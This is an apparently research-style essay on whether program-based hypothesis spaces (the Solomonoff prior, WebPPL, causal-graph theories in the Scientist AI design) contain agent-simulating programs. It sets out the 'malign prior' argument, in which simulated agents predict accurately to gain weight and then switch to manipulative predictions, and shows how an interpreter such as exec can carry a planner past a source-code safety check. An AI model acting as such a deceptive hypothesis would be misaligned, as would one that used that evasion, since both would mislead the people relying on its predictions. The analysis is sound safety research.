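# Why Turing-complete program hypothesis spaces still contain agent-simulating programs, and which restrictions remove them

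## Theories as programs, and what it means for one to contain an agent

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of theories, called its hypothesis class, gives each one a weight, and adjusts the weights as data come in. A theory outside the class never gets any weight, whatever the data. Computer scientists often write the theories as programs because a program is exact, a machine can run it to produce predictions, and its length roughly measures the theory's complexity. Some proposals for safer AI, including Scientist AI, would have a system explain its observations with such theories and prefer the short ones.

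A program can carry out any computation, including the deliberations of an agent with goals. A large enough class of programs will therefore contain some that simulate agents, and several researchers worry that such an agent could steer the learner's predictions to serve its own goals.

### Two programs for ten zeros

Suppose the data are ten zeros and the learner has to predict the eleventh bit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two small Python programs that fit these data. One prints 0 forever, and the other prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The second program is longer because it needs a counter and a second loop.

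A program's prior is its weight before any data arrive, and its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the data. Its posterior, the weight after the data, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the programs add up to one. Suppose the first program takes 20 bits and the second 30 (real lengths depend on the language), and each extra bit halves the prior. The prior odds are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the first program, which prints all zeros. Both programs print ten zeros with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior odds are still 1,024 to 1. The learner therefore gives the next zero a probability of 1,024/1,025. If a 1 appears instead, the all-zeros program's posterior falls permanently to zero and the other program's rises to one.

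Ten observations did not distinguish these two programs, because data can only distinguish theories that predict those data differently. Until the programs' predictions differ, only the prior determines which one is favored.

### Probabilistic programs and the universal machine

Most useful theories involve chance. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs and so defines a probability distribution over possible data. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, treat a model as a simulator that makes random choices. Their languages add to ordinary code the instructions "sample", which draws a random value, and "observe", which ties part of the run to a value in the data. One of their simplest models draws a coin's unknown bias from a distribution and then tosses the coin. If all biases start out equally likely, this program gives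 ten zeros in a row a probability of 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Given those ten zeros, the probability of another is 11/12. In this field, working back from the tosses to the bias is called inference.

A language is universal, or Turing-complete, if one can write any computation in it, including an interpreter for any other language. The theoretical version is a universal Turing machine. In Neth's presentation, the machine reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes to a one-way output tape, so it can never take back a bit it has printed. The Solomonoff prior, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, gives a string b on a universal machine U the weight

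λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ))

where the sum runs over all minimal programs ρ that make U print something starting with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits. "Minimal" means that no shorter opening segment of ρ would already do the job, which keeps the sum from counting one program many times over. Roughly, λ_U(b) is the chance that U prints b when somebody feeds it coin tosses in place of a program. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰. A string gains weight from having a short program and also from having many programs.

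*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* goes through the proof that this is equivalent to a learner choosing among theories. The random code begins with a description of a particular machine, and the remaining bits are that machine's input. Drawing the whole code at random is therefore equivalent to first drawing a probabilistic law, with briefly describable laws more likely, and then drawing the data from that law. The hypothesis class contains every law that a program can approximate from below. This breadth is attractive because the learner's predictions converge on the right ones, if the data go on long enough, for any computable process that produces the data, even one that an adversary picked to make prediction hard.

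A program's length depends on the machine, and Neth points out that on a suitably "gruesome" machine the program for ten zeros followed by ones is the shorter of the two. The priors of two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor and their predictions converge with more data, but the factor can be large. The Solomonoff prior is also uncomputable, so a real system would have to use an approximation. Neth's main result is that computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so the theoretical guarantees do not automatically carry over to them.

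The formula also has no term for running time, so a 200-bit program that runs for longer than the age of the universe gets the same weight as one that finishes immediately.

### The argument that this prior is malign

Paul Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu later wrote it up at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu considers a learner that uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a certain person will type next, and lists four programs that could do this. One simulates the person and the immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, another our universe from its beginning, and the last a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. Each then reads off the typing. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so the larger simulation can be the shorter program. The starting state of a universe may take fewer bits to write down than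 the present state of a room with somebody in it. The program that simulates the other universe could be the shortest if that universe has simpler laws than ours. Simple laws can produce complex behavior (Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule), so a world in which agents evolve might take very few bits to specify.

Agents in such a world might work out that their own physics is a short program, and that somebody elsewhere may be weighting programs by length and acting on the results. They could then pick a spot that a simple read-out rule would sample and write accurate predictions of the other party's data there, which would increase their program's weight. When an important decision came up, they would switch to writing whatever served them. Xu argues that this switch adds nothing to the program's length, because the agents arrive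 at the plan by reasoning and nobody has to write it into the program. This is a reply to the objection that a program which predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one which only predicts correctly, and so must lose to it.

Researchers dispute nearly every step of this argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a blog post by a former sceptic, grants that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but still guesses that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign" in practice. The post compares the length of the laws of the agents' universe with the number of bits needed to specify our planet and the particular predictor on it. The agents have some advantage because they would only try to influence decision makers, so their program can leave much of that location unspecified. A plain simulation of our universe has to single out one sensor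 from all the places where observations might come from, including the insides of stars.

But the same post lists many things that have to go right. The other universe must be simple, and it must evolve intelligent life fairly early, because a very late date may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they will never visit and have enough computing power to simulate those universes. They also cannot compute the prior they hope to influence, because they live in a computable world. Even if all this holds, their hypothesis slowly loses weight as time passes without interference.

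*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that any very capable predictor that takes seriously the chance of being inside a simulation could end up deferring to the presumed simulators, whether or not it uses the Solomonoff prior's weighting by program length. If that is right, choosing a better hypothesis class would not be enough to fix the problem. The post adds that this probably doesn't matter in practice in the intermediate term. The question is hard to settle by experiment because nobody can run the Solomonoff prior, and the answer depends on program lengths that nobody has measured.

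### Modelled people, planners and malign hypotheses

The word "agent" covers several things in these discussions, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Often a theory models people because the data are about people. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* uses the example of a person who sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year, while a learner outside tries to predict what the person will say at the end. Any decent theory of those data has to describe the person somehow. But many theories about people contain no agent. For example, a program that predicts that 60 percent of commuters will catch the early train can just apply a fixed probability, without simulating any commuter.

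A planner is code that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks among them. Van de Meent and colleagues describe one for board games that tries out several moves in simulation, simulates the opponent's reply to each, continues until the game reaches a position of known value, and chooses the move with the best chance of winning. A program that predicts a strong chess player may well contain a routine like this, since the player's moves are hard to predict without looking for good ones. The routine's goal is to win at chess, regardless of what the learner ends up predicting. Planners also appear in theories about things other than people, such as foraging animals or delivery robots.

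In a malign hypothesis, the simulated agent predicts the data well in order to gain influence over the learner, and later distorts its predictions. In the sealed-room example, alien civilisations guess what data the learner has seen so far and continue the sequence with bits that would suit them, such as a manipulative message. The post adds that the aliens might build real planets much like Earth and use hidden machines to interfere with what the person in the room says. A program for that scenario contains a model of the person that is accurate until the interference begins. Until then, it assigns the data the same likelihood as the honest model does, so the learner cannot use that data to tell them apart, as with the two programs for ten zeros.

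Only malign hypotheses are hazardous. A hypothesis is malign because of what its simulated agent wants and what that agent knows about the learner, whereas a rule about length, loops or running time restricts only the program's form. Such a rule can remove malign hypotheses by leaving too little room or time for a planner, but it then also removes the chess player and quite possibly the person in the sealed room. A class with room for a chess planner does not necessarily have room for a civilisation that reasons about who might be using its output, which may need much more.

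### Membership, weight and cost

Three questions help in assessing each restriction. The first, membership, is whether the restricted class still contains an agent-simulating program, meaning one whose execution includes a process that chooses actions or outputs by their expected consequences for a goal. The second, weight, is how much total probability such programs can get, before and after the data. The third is which useful theories the restriction excludes.

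Weight has a direct bearing on safety. Suppose malign hypotheses hold a share w of the posterior. The learner's probability for the next observation is

P = (1 − w) · P_rest + w · P_malign

where P_rest is the prediction of all the other theories combined. P can differ from P_rest by at most w. If the share is one in a million, malign hypotheses can move any single prediction by no more than one in a million. That is negligible when the question is whether it will rain. It is less comforting when the event in question is a catastrophe to which the honest theories give odds of one in a billion, because there the malign share could supply most of the answer.

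The fact that a class contains agents is not enough to show that the agents matter, though people who argue about these classes sometimes treat it as enough. A toy class of four programs shows what else is needed. Program A prints zeros forever. Program B prints ten zeros and then ones. Program C tosses a fair coin for every bit. Program D contains a planner for a game with two moves, 0 and 1. At each turn it works out which move leads to the better result and prints it, and its first ten moves all happen to be 0. The program lengths are invented, and the prior again halves with each extra bit. The last column covers the case where the data go on for another 200 bits and turn out to be the record of Program D's game.

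| Program | Length (bits) | Prior | After ten zeros | After 200 more bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: zeros forever | 20 | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0 |
| B: ten zeros, then ones | 30 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0 |
| C: fair coin | 22 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| D: planner | 120 | 6 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | almost 1 |

D is in the class from the start and fits the first ten bits perfectly. Its weight after those ten zeros is still under one part in 10³⁰, because A fits just as well and is 100 bits shorter. A learner with this class and these data could ignore D.

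The game record changes that. A fails at the first 1, and B fails at the first 0 after the opening ten. That leaves C, the coin, whose weight relative to D halves with every bit. D is 98 bits longer than C, so the two have equal weight after 98 bits of data, and by the end D has practically all the weight. The class and the prior have not changed. A program's length matters in comparison with the other programs that predict the same data equally well, which is why Xu says that a universe of agents need not be simple in any absolute sense.

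D is harmless because its planner's only goal is to win the game. But the numbers in the table would be the same if D were replaced by a malign 120-bit program whose agent reproduces all 210 bits of the game record and intends to depart from it at the next bit. The prior can protect against such a program only if the program is longer than the honest one, and the dispute over the Solomonoff prior is largely about whether it would be.

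Removing D from the class eliminates both the malign version and the harmless one. If the data are all zeros, the removal has no noticeable effect on the learner's predictions. But if the data are the game, the coin is the only surviving theory, so the learner will give every move a probability of one half for as long as the game lasts.

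## A general-purpose probabilistic programming language

The loosest restriction requires each of a learner's theories to be a program in a general-purpose probabilistic language. Church, which appeared in 2008, adds random choice to a dialect of Lisp. WebPPL builds on JavaScript, and Pyro on Python. All three have functions, recursion and unbounded data structures, so they are Turing-complete.

The requirement excludes theories that exist only as vague prose, but nothing that a computer could use to make predictions. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) observe in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that the most expressive of these languages can all describe the same class of distributions, namely those that a machine with a supply of random bits can sample to any accuracy. If a computer can simulate a civilisation of scheming agents, a program in any of these languages can too.

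That settles membership. The weight of such a program could still differ enormously from one language to another.

### The cost of an interpreter

Take a language A and write ℓ(p) for the length in bits of a program p. Each program defines a distribution over data, and μ_p(x) is the probability that p's output begins with the string x. A learner that halves the prior for every extra bit predicts with the mixture

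M_A(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)) · μ_p(x)

where the sum runs over all programs in A. The prior weights add up to at most one, provided that no complete program is also the opening part of a longer one.

Now take a second language, B, and suppose that somebody writes an interpreter for A in it, c bits long. Put the interpreter in front of any A-program p and you have a B-program of c + ℓ(p) bits that makes the same predictions as p. B's mixture contains all of these programs, and others besides, so for every string x

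M_B(x) ≥ Σ_p 2^(−c−ℓ(p)) · μ_p(x) = 2^(−c) · M_A(x)

If an interpreter for B can be written in A in c′ bits, then M_A(x) ≥ 2^(−c′) · M_B(x). A compiler also works if the program contains both the compiler and the source text, and runs the compiled code. The constants c and c′ depend on the two languages but not on the data.

The same argument applies to any subset of the programs, such as those that simulate agents. Their total prior weight in B is at least 2^(−c) times their total in A. The denominator of the posterior can also be larger in B, by a factor of up to 2^(c′). Their share of the posterior in B is therefore at least 2^(−c−c′) times their share in A, however much data is observed.

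*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) compares Solomonoff's prior, which comes from feeding coin tosses to a universal machine, with a universal mixture, a weighted sum over every theory that a program can approximate from below. Earlier work had shown that each is at least a constant times the other. The paper proves the stronger result that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

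One direction follows because, as explained earlier, the opening bits of a random code select a particular machine. The proof of the other direction takes any mixture and splits each theory's weight into powers of one half. A theory with weight 3/8, for example, gets one codeword of two bits and another of three, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. A machine that reads a codeword and then runs the matching theory has the original mixture as its Solomonoff prior. A length-weighted mixture over WebPPL programs is therefore itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine, and the dispute over whether such priors are malign applies to it too.

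The "(Non-)" in the title refers to a broader class, the universally dominant priors. A prior is universally dominant if, for each theory ρ, it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that ρ gives it. For Solomonoff's prior, *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states this bound as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x), where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for ρ. Some universally dominant priors are not mixtures over programs, but the standard convergence proof needs only dominance. Replacing the mixture with another dominant prior would therefore not remove the agents, since their predictions would still have a guaranteed minimum influence.

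### Programs that go silent and programs that condition

Each μ_p in the derivation is strictly a semimeasure, so the term "distribution" is slightly inaccurate. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of a string's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Consider a program that prints a 0, tosses a fair coin, and then either keeps printing zeros or enters a loop that prints nothing. Its output begins with 0 with probability 1, with 00 with probability one half, and with 01 with probability zero. The probabilities of the two continuations add up to only one half because the program never prints a second bit if it enters the silent loop.

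This happens at every string in a Solomonoff prior. Wood and colleagues prove it by considering programs that copy another program's output for the length of the string and then stop. No algorithm can filter out the silent programs, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever finishes). In practice, people rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to 1. The inequalities between M_A and M_B also hold for semimeasures, because deriving them doesn't require any probabilities to sum to 1.

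Probabilistic languages also support conditioning, which lets a program state a condition and keep only the runs in which it holds. Conditioning on something discrete adds no new power, because a program can already use a loop to run the model, check the condition, and start again if the check fails. The loop finishes with probability one if the condition has a nonzero probability of holding. If that probability is zero, the program outputs nothing.

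Conditioning on real numbers is harder. Ackerman and colleagues construct a simple case in which a coin flip decides whether to draw from a distribution concentrated on the rational numbers or one concentrated on the irrationals. Given the exact number drawn, the outcome of the flip is certain. But a computer reads a real number digit by digit, and it cannot determine from finitely many digits whether the number is rational. Their main result is stronger. They construct a pair of quantities, each of which a program can sample, such that the conditional distribution of one given the other encodes the answer to the halting problem. No program can compute that distribution, even though a few lines of code with a conditioning statement define it. They show with a further construction that a conditional distribution can be uncomputable even when it is smooth.

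A language with exact conditioning on real numbers can therefore define theories that no ordinary program computes, and the inequality in one direction may fail. The other direction, which is the one that matters for safety, still holds, because adding conditioning to a universal language only enlarges the class and so removes no agent-simulating programs. The complication rarely comes up in ordinary modelling. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable for discrete quantities, for models with a computable conditional density, and for measurements blurred by independent noise with a bounded, computable density. Computable conditioning can still be slow. Even in the finite case, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can sample a random string given its image under a one-way function, a function easy to compute and hard to reverse.

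### A language with awkward syntax

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a small example of how an interpreter undoes a restriction. Xu imagines a language called python^10 that edits the source text before running it in an ordinary Python interpreter. Outside quotation marks, it deletes any letter or digit that does not occur ten times in a row and replaces each run of ten with a single copy. A program that prints "Hello, world!" must therefore repeat each letter of "print" ten times.

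But Python has a function called exec that runs quoted text as code, and python^10 leaves quoted text alone. So a programmer can type each letter of "exec" ten times and put an ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks. By Xu's rule, the greeting takes 67 characters when written directly and 66 with exec.

Suppose a Python program has N letters and digits outside quotation marks and R other characters. It takes 10N + R characters when written directly in python^10, and N + R + 44 when written through exec. Of those 44 characters, 40 spell exec and four are brackets and quotation marks. The exec version is shorter once N reaches five, and for a program with a thousand letters it saves almost nine thousand characters. In the terms of the earlier derivation, python^10 contains a Python interpreter that takes 44 characters, or 352 bits at eight bits per character.

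If python^10 also had a safety check that rejected any source text containing a planner, the check would miss a planner inside a quoted string passed to exec, because it reads only the code outside the quotation marks. Xu concludes that the shortest program for almost any task would go through exec and so lack whatever safety property the new syntax had. A prior that favours short programs would then favour the programs that bypass the check.

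Removing exec only increases the overhead. The shortest way to express a sufficiently complicated program is then to write an interpreter for a more convenient language in python^10 and write the program in that language. A 2,000-letter interpreter takes 20,000 characters in python^10, so this is shorter than writing the program directly in python^10 once the program has more than about 2,200 letters. A theory detailed enough to simulate a world with people in it would presumably be longer than that.

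Some safety properties still hold when a program runs inside an interpreter. If the machine has no network connection, the interpreted program has none either. But simulating an agent requires only computation, and a universal language can by definition express any computation. A source-code check can therefore exclude agents only if the language cannot express an interpreter. Any machine-checked fragment, including SafeStan, would have to meet this condition.

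### A planner in ten lines

An agent-simulating program need not be long or exotic. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017), builds planners in WebPPL, mostly in order to model human choices. One of its simplest agents lives on a line of whole numbers. It starts at 0, can step left, stay put or step right, and scores a point whenever it is at 3. With shorter names and tighter layout, the code is:

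```
var act = function(s, t) { return Infer({ model() {
  var a = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1]);
  factor(100 * eu(s, a, t));
  return a; }}); };
var eu = function(s, a, t) {
  var u = s === 3 ? 1 : 0;
  return t === 1 ? u : u + expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var b = sample(act(s + a, t - 1));
    return eu(s + a, b, t - 1); }})); };
sample(act(0, 4));
```

The first line defines a function, act, that takes the agent's position, s, and the number of moves left, t, and returns a probability for each possible move. Infer, WebPPL's built-in inference procedure, computes how likely each result is across the possible runs of the model inside it. The second line draws a move at random, with −1 for left, 0 for staying and 1 for right. The third line uses factor to add a number to the logarithm of a run's probability, so a move whose expected score is one point higher ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The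 fourth line returns the move.

Line 5 defines eu, the expected score from making move a at position s with t moves left. Line 6 contains the agent's goal, one point at position 3 and none elsewhere. Line 7 returns that score if this is the last move, and otherwise adds the average score from later moves. To find that average, line 8 uses act to draw the agent's next move from its new position, and line 9 uses eu to score that move. The last line puts the agent at 0 with four moves left and draws its first move.

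With four moves, the agent can score only by stepping right on every move before the last, so it steps right with a probability of about 1 − 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The program meets the definition of an agent-simulating program because it compares moves by their expected consequences for a goal. A ban on nested inference would reject the program as written, because one Infer runs inside another, but in a universal language anyone could rewrite it with ordinary loops or recursion.

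Without unnecessary spaces, the ten lines take 264 characters. At eight bits per character, that is 2,112 bits, which gives a prior weight of 2⁻²¹¹², or about 10⁻⁶³⁶. A more compact encoding works on symbols instead, counting each name, number and punctuation mark as one. The program has 145 symbols, of which only 36 are different. A code with room for 64 symbols needs six bits for each, which reduces the length to 870 bits and raises the prior weight to about 10⁻²⁶². Both figures leave out the implementations of Infer and expectation, which WebPPL provides.

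These are tiny numbers, and in a world this simple the planner would stay negligible. The rule "step towards 3" fits in about fifteen characters, contains no planner, and makes the same predictions wherever the agent's choice affects its score. The planner only becomes competitive when no shorter rule fits the data. Evans and colleagues later use nearly the same pair of functions for Bob, who leaves work and wants dinner. Bob's map shows streets, two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian salad bar, with a score for each restaurant and a small penalty for each step. A table of Bob's routes would need new entries for every starting point and every new town, whereas the planner needs only the new map. With enough varied data about Bob, the planner is therefore no longer at a disadvantage for being longer.

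Such programs might be very useful to a learner. In another of the book's examples, someone has ten days to do a task and keeps putting it off. With two days left, a theory that assumes the person plans consistently gives a probability of only 0.005 that they will do the work at the last minute. A theory that also allows for planners who give too much weight to immediate effort puts the probability at about 0.2. Both theories contain a planner, and the theory that fits ordinary experience better contains the more elaborate one. A universal language can express both, so it excludes as few useful theories as any format can.

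None of these planners is malign. Turning one into a malign hypothesis would take more code, possibly much more, but nothing in WebPPL prevents it.

### When the constant matters

The best reply to the equivalence argument is that constants matter. A constant of 1,000 bits in an exponent is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, though mathematicians ignore such constants because they stay fixed as the data grow. If every agent-simulating program in a language needed a 1,000-bit interpreter, those programs would still be in the class but might have no practical influence. A malign share of 10⁻³⁰¹ is harmless even when the event in question has odds of one in a billion.

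The arithmetic in the reply is correct, and real languages do differ by amounts like this. Xu reports program lengths of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes for Conway's Game of Life, depending on the language, a difference of 720 bits between the shortest and the longest. Just switching the number-line planner from eight-bit characters to six-bit symbols shortened it by 1,242 bits.

Whether the penalty helps depends on who else has to pay it. Suppose that an honest theory of some data takes 5,050 bits in the original language and a malign one takes 5,000. (The lengths are invented, and the malign theory is the shorter of the two because that is the case people worry about.)

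| Language | Honest theory | Malign theory | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,050 bits | 5,000 bits | 2⁵⁰ to 1 for the malign theory |
| New, both theories need the interpreter | 6,050 bits | 6,000 bits | 2⁵⁰ to 1 for the malign theory |
| New, only the malign theory needs it | 5,050 bits | 6,000 bits | 2⁹⁵⁰ to 1 for the honest theory |

In python^10, the awkward syntax makes every complicated theory long, so both theories would go through exec and the 352 bits would cancel out. To get the odds in the last row, a designer needs a language in which honest theories are short when written directly and malign ones are not.

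One can force this result by giving short codes to a list of theories that people have examined and trust, and requiring a 1,000-bit prefix before any program in the full universal language, which covers everything else. The resulting prior is still universal. A lemma in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) covers this kind of construction. It shows that shrinking any universal mixture by a positive factor and giving the freed weight to any chosen theory yields another universal mixture.

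The list protects the learner only as long as a theory on it predicts the data well. Suppose the right theory is missing from the list, and the listed theories lose an average of one bit per observation to it. After about a thousand observations, programs behind the key have made up the whole penalty. The learner is then relying on the unrestricted language, where the odds between honest and malign theories are the same as they were at the start. A learner meant to find explanations that nobody has thought of yet would often reach this point.

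The detour can also reduce accuracy. For a deterministic sequence, the number of wrong predictions a Solomonoff learner makes is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for that sequence. A thousand extra bits can therefore lead to on the order of a thousand extra mistakes before the learner finds a good theory that wasn't on the list.

### Bad universal languages

Leike and Hutter show how badly the choice of language can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI puts a universal prior on its possible environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They describe their results as "entirely negative".

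In one construction, a rigged universal machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all the scramblings, the agent's observations no longer depend on its actions. If the agent cares only about the first m steps, it then values every policy equally, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more alarming. It starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing", and adds an environment called the trap. While the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior gives the trap almost all the weight and leaves a small fraction, say 0.001, for the ordinary prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth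 less than 0.001 in expectation, and the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Observations made while following the policy can't change these weights, because the trap and the ordinary prior predict the same observations until the agent deviates.

A very small constant is enough for this. When the fraction is 0.001, the rigged machine needs an interpreter of only ten bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. As a result, AIXI on one universal machine can score close to the lowest possible value on an intelligence measure defined with another, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the highest.

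These results concern an agent that acts, whereas most of the theories at issue here belong to a learner that only predicts. Prediction is more robust, because the next observation arrives whatever the learner predicted, so a wrong theory eventually loses weight. Leike and Hutter confirm that for Solomonoff prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. They also describe an intermediate case, in which an AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. Under a dogmatic prior, it can stick with a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts properly, since a threat about later rewards no longer affects it. Systems that use predictions to choose actions, and whose actions affect what they observe next, are closer to AIXI than the theorem about pure prediction might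 suggest.

### Choosing a language that penalises agents

If the language matters this much, it would help to have a principled way to choose it. In 2010, Markus Müller assumed that the probability of one universal machine simulating another depends on the length of the interpreter, and looked for a stable distribution over machines that would single out the natural ones. He found that none exists. Hutter has suggested requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that this leaves the same problem of choosing the reference machine. Their bounds also imply that this requirement would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors, because the interpreters can be fairly short in both directions for a policy as simple as "do nothing". In 2015, they wrote that they saw no solution to the problem of choosing a machine.

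Finding a language that penalises agents without also penalising good theories is a separate problem from finding one that is natural in general, and it isn't obviously easier. WebPPL looks like an especially poor choice, because Infer and expectation are most of what a planner needs. Removing them would lengthen the ten-line program by the code needed to enumerate moves and average scores. But the theories about Bob's dinner and the person putting off a task would grow by the same code, as would any honest theory that has to simulate people in detail, so the odds between honest and malign theories of human behaviour would hardly change. A language without convenient planning tools could make a real difference for data about tides or chemical reactions, where good theories don't need a planner.

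The penalty also has to cover every kind of agent, because Xu's argument needs only one simple world whose inhabitants want to influence the learner. Xu says such inhabitants would concentrate on learners whose language gives their own world a short description. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, which gives these agents an advantage of 20 to 30 bits, and he adds about ten more because they would care only about important decisions. If someone found a language that imposed a thousand-bit penalty on agents alone, that advantage of about 30 to 40 bits would not come close to overcoming it.

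A language designer cannot rely on a compiler to identify exactly which programs simulate agents and penalize them. Suppose q is a program that contains no agent, and a new program runs q and then starts the number-line planner if q halts. The new program simulates an agent exactly when q halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every q. A compiler could penalize every program it cannot show to be free of agents, but those would always include an interpreter that can run any program. Penalizing the interpreter also penalizes every theory that needs it, including theories that involve no agents, and rejecting it leaves a language that is no longer universal.

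## Sparse causal theories with a preference for short ones

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing an AI's theories as causal graphs, which list statements about the world with the direct causes of each. Such a graph does not look much like a programming language and has no obvious place for an interpreter. The proposed design, the Scientist AI, would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect its preference for short theories to work against theories with hidden agendas.

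### What a causal theory contains

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. Each theory consists of logical statements, in ordinary or formal language, such as "it rained last night" or "the grass is wet". Arrows run from each statement to its direct effects. The direct causes of a statement are its parents, and a mechanism gives the statement's probability for every combination of them. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per statement:

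P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A graph is sparse if its statements have few parents. For a theory with 20 true-or-false statements, a table with a probability for every combination needs 1,048,575 numbers. If no statement has more than two parents, 80 numbers are enough, because each statement needs at most four.

Bengio and colleagues expect sparsity to come from the prior, which falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express a theory in some chosen language. They do not set a maximum number of parents. If each number in the example takes eight bits, a third parent for one statement adds four numbers, or 32 bits, plus about four bits to name the parent. The extra parent is worth having only if it improves the theory's predictions by more than 36 bits in total. The prior favours many simple mechanisms over a few complicated ones. A mechanism can still contain a long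 formula, or even the parameters of a specialised machine-learning model, but Bengio and colleagues call that a last resort because such theories would not be compact.

They also don't limit the length of a theory, because they want to keep the class expressive. Long theories stay in it with exponentially small weight. Nobody can list and weigh all the theories, so a neural network would learn to generate them roughly in proportion to their posterior. Researchers have tried such methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to handle.

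In 2024, Bengio planned to represent hypotheses as computer programs of any size and form, with a prior proportional to 2^(−L) for a program of L bits. The 2025 design instead uses logical statements that form causal models. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give a more recent account of the work at LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. In that account, a generator proposes causal hypotheses whose variables get their meaning from the repeated use of the same words in many contexts, and a separate estimator supplies the probabilities. They base their safety case mainly on how they train the estimator. But according to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the training still aims at a Bayesian posterior, so it matters which theories that posterior favours.

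### The double penalty

Bengio and colleagues discuss Christiano's worry about malign hypotheses. They give two reasons for thinking such hypotheses would do badly, but add that "more research is needed to understand this threat model".

A sparse causal theory that contains an agent gets a lower prior partly because it is longer. The world model is a collection of variables, each with few direct causes, so adding an agent with goals would mean adding bits to the mechanisms. Ten extra bits divide the prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and elaborate agentic behaviour would probably take many more.

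The other reason is that adding agentic behaviour to a theory risks making its predictions worse, which lowers its likelihood. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, so the inference machine is a neural network with a limited size, training time and running time. If the network uses some of these resources for a long-term plan to take over, it has less left for prediction.

This second penalty acts partly through how the system scores theories. At scale, the inference machine itself has to estimate how probable the data are under each theory, and it tends to underestimate that probability when the calculation takes a lot of computation. For example, the equations of quantum physics apply in principle to a large molecule, but the network could not work out their consequences accurately. The system would therefore favour a chemical theory that is less general but needs much less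 computation. A theory that involves planning should likewise score lower when the data do not require planning.

Both penalties fit into one equation. Let H be an honest theory, and let M be a malign one that is d bits longer. Then

log₂(posterior odds of M to H) = −d + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N

where g_t is the base-2 logarithm of the probability M gave to observation t divided by the probability H gave to it. A positive g_t means that M predicted that observation better. Bengio and colleagues argue in effect that d is large and that the g terms are zero or negative.

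### How quickly data repay ten bits

They are right about a theory that adds to H an agent that stays idle until some later date. Its predictions match H's until then, so every g is zero and the odds against it remain 1,024 to 1.

But if M predicts better than H by an average of even 0.00001 bits per observation, this advantage cancels the ten-bit penalty after a million observations. After two million, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in M's favour.

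A biased coin shows how small this advantage is. Suppose H assigns heads a probability of one half and M assigns it the true probability. The table gives the bias at which M catches up, on average, after a million tosses.

| Extra length of M | Advantage needed per toss | True chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.00001 bits | 50.19% |
| 1,000 bits | 0.001 bits | 51.86% |
| 100,000 bits | 0.1 bits | 68.4% |

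In the first row, chance typically shifts M's total by about five bits either way, so a ten-bit penalty is not much larger than the noise. A 100,000-bit penalty is hard to overcome unless H is missing something important.

So the size of the penalty matters less than whether M can predict anything that H cannot, and data about people offer many opportunities for this. In the earlier example of someone putting off a task, the two theories gave last-minute work probabilities of 0.2 and 0.005. Each observation of last-minute work therefore favors the theory that allows for procrastination by log₂(0.2/0.005), or about 5.3 bits, so two observations are enough to offset a ten-bit penalty.

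With data like these, the posterior will include theories that contain harmless planners. Once the best benign theory contains a planner, a malign theory needs extra bits only to specify a different goal and some way for its planner to know about the learner. Nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

### Agents that arise from a short theory

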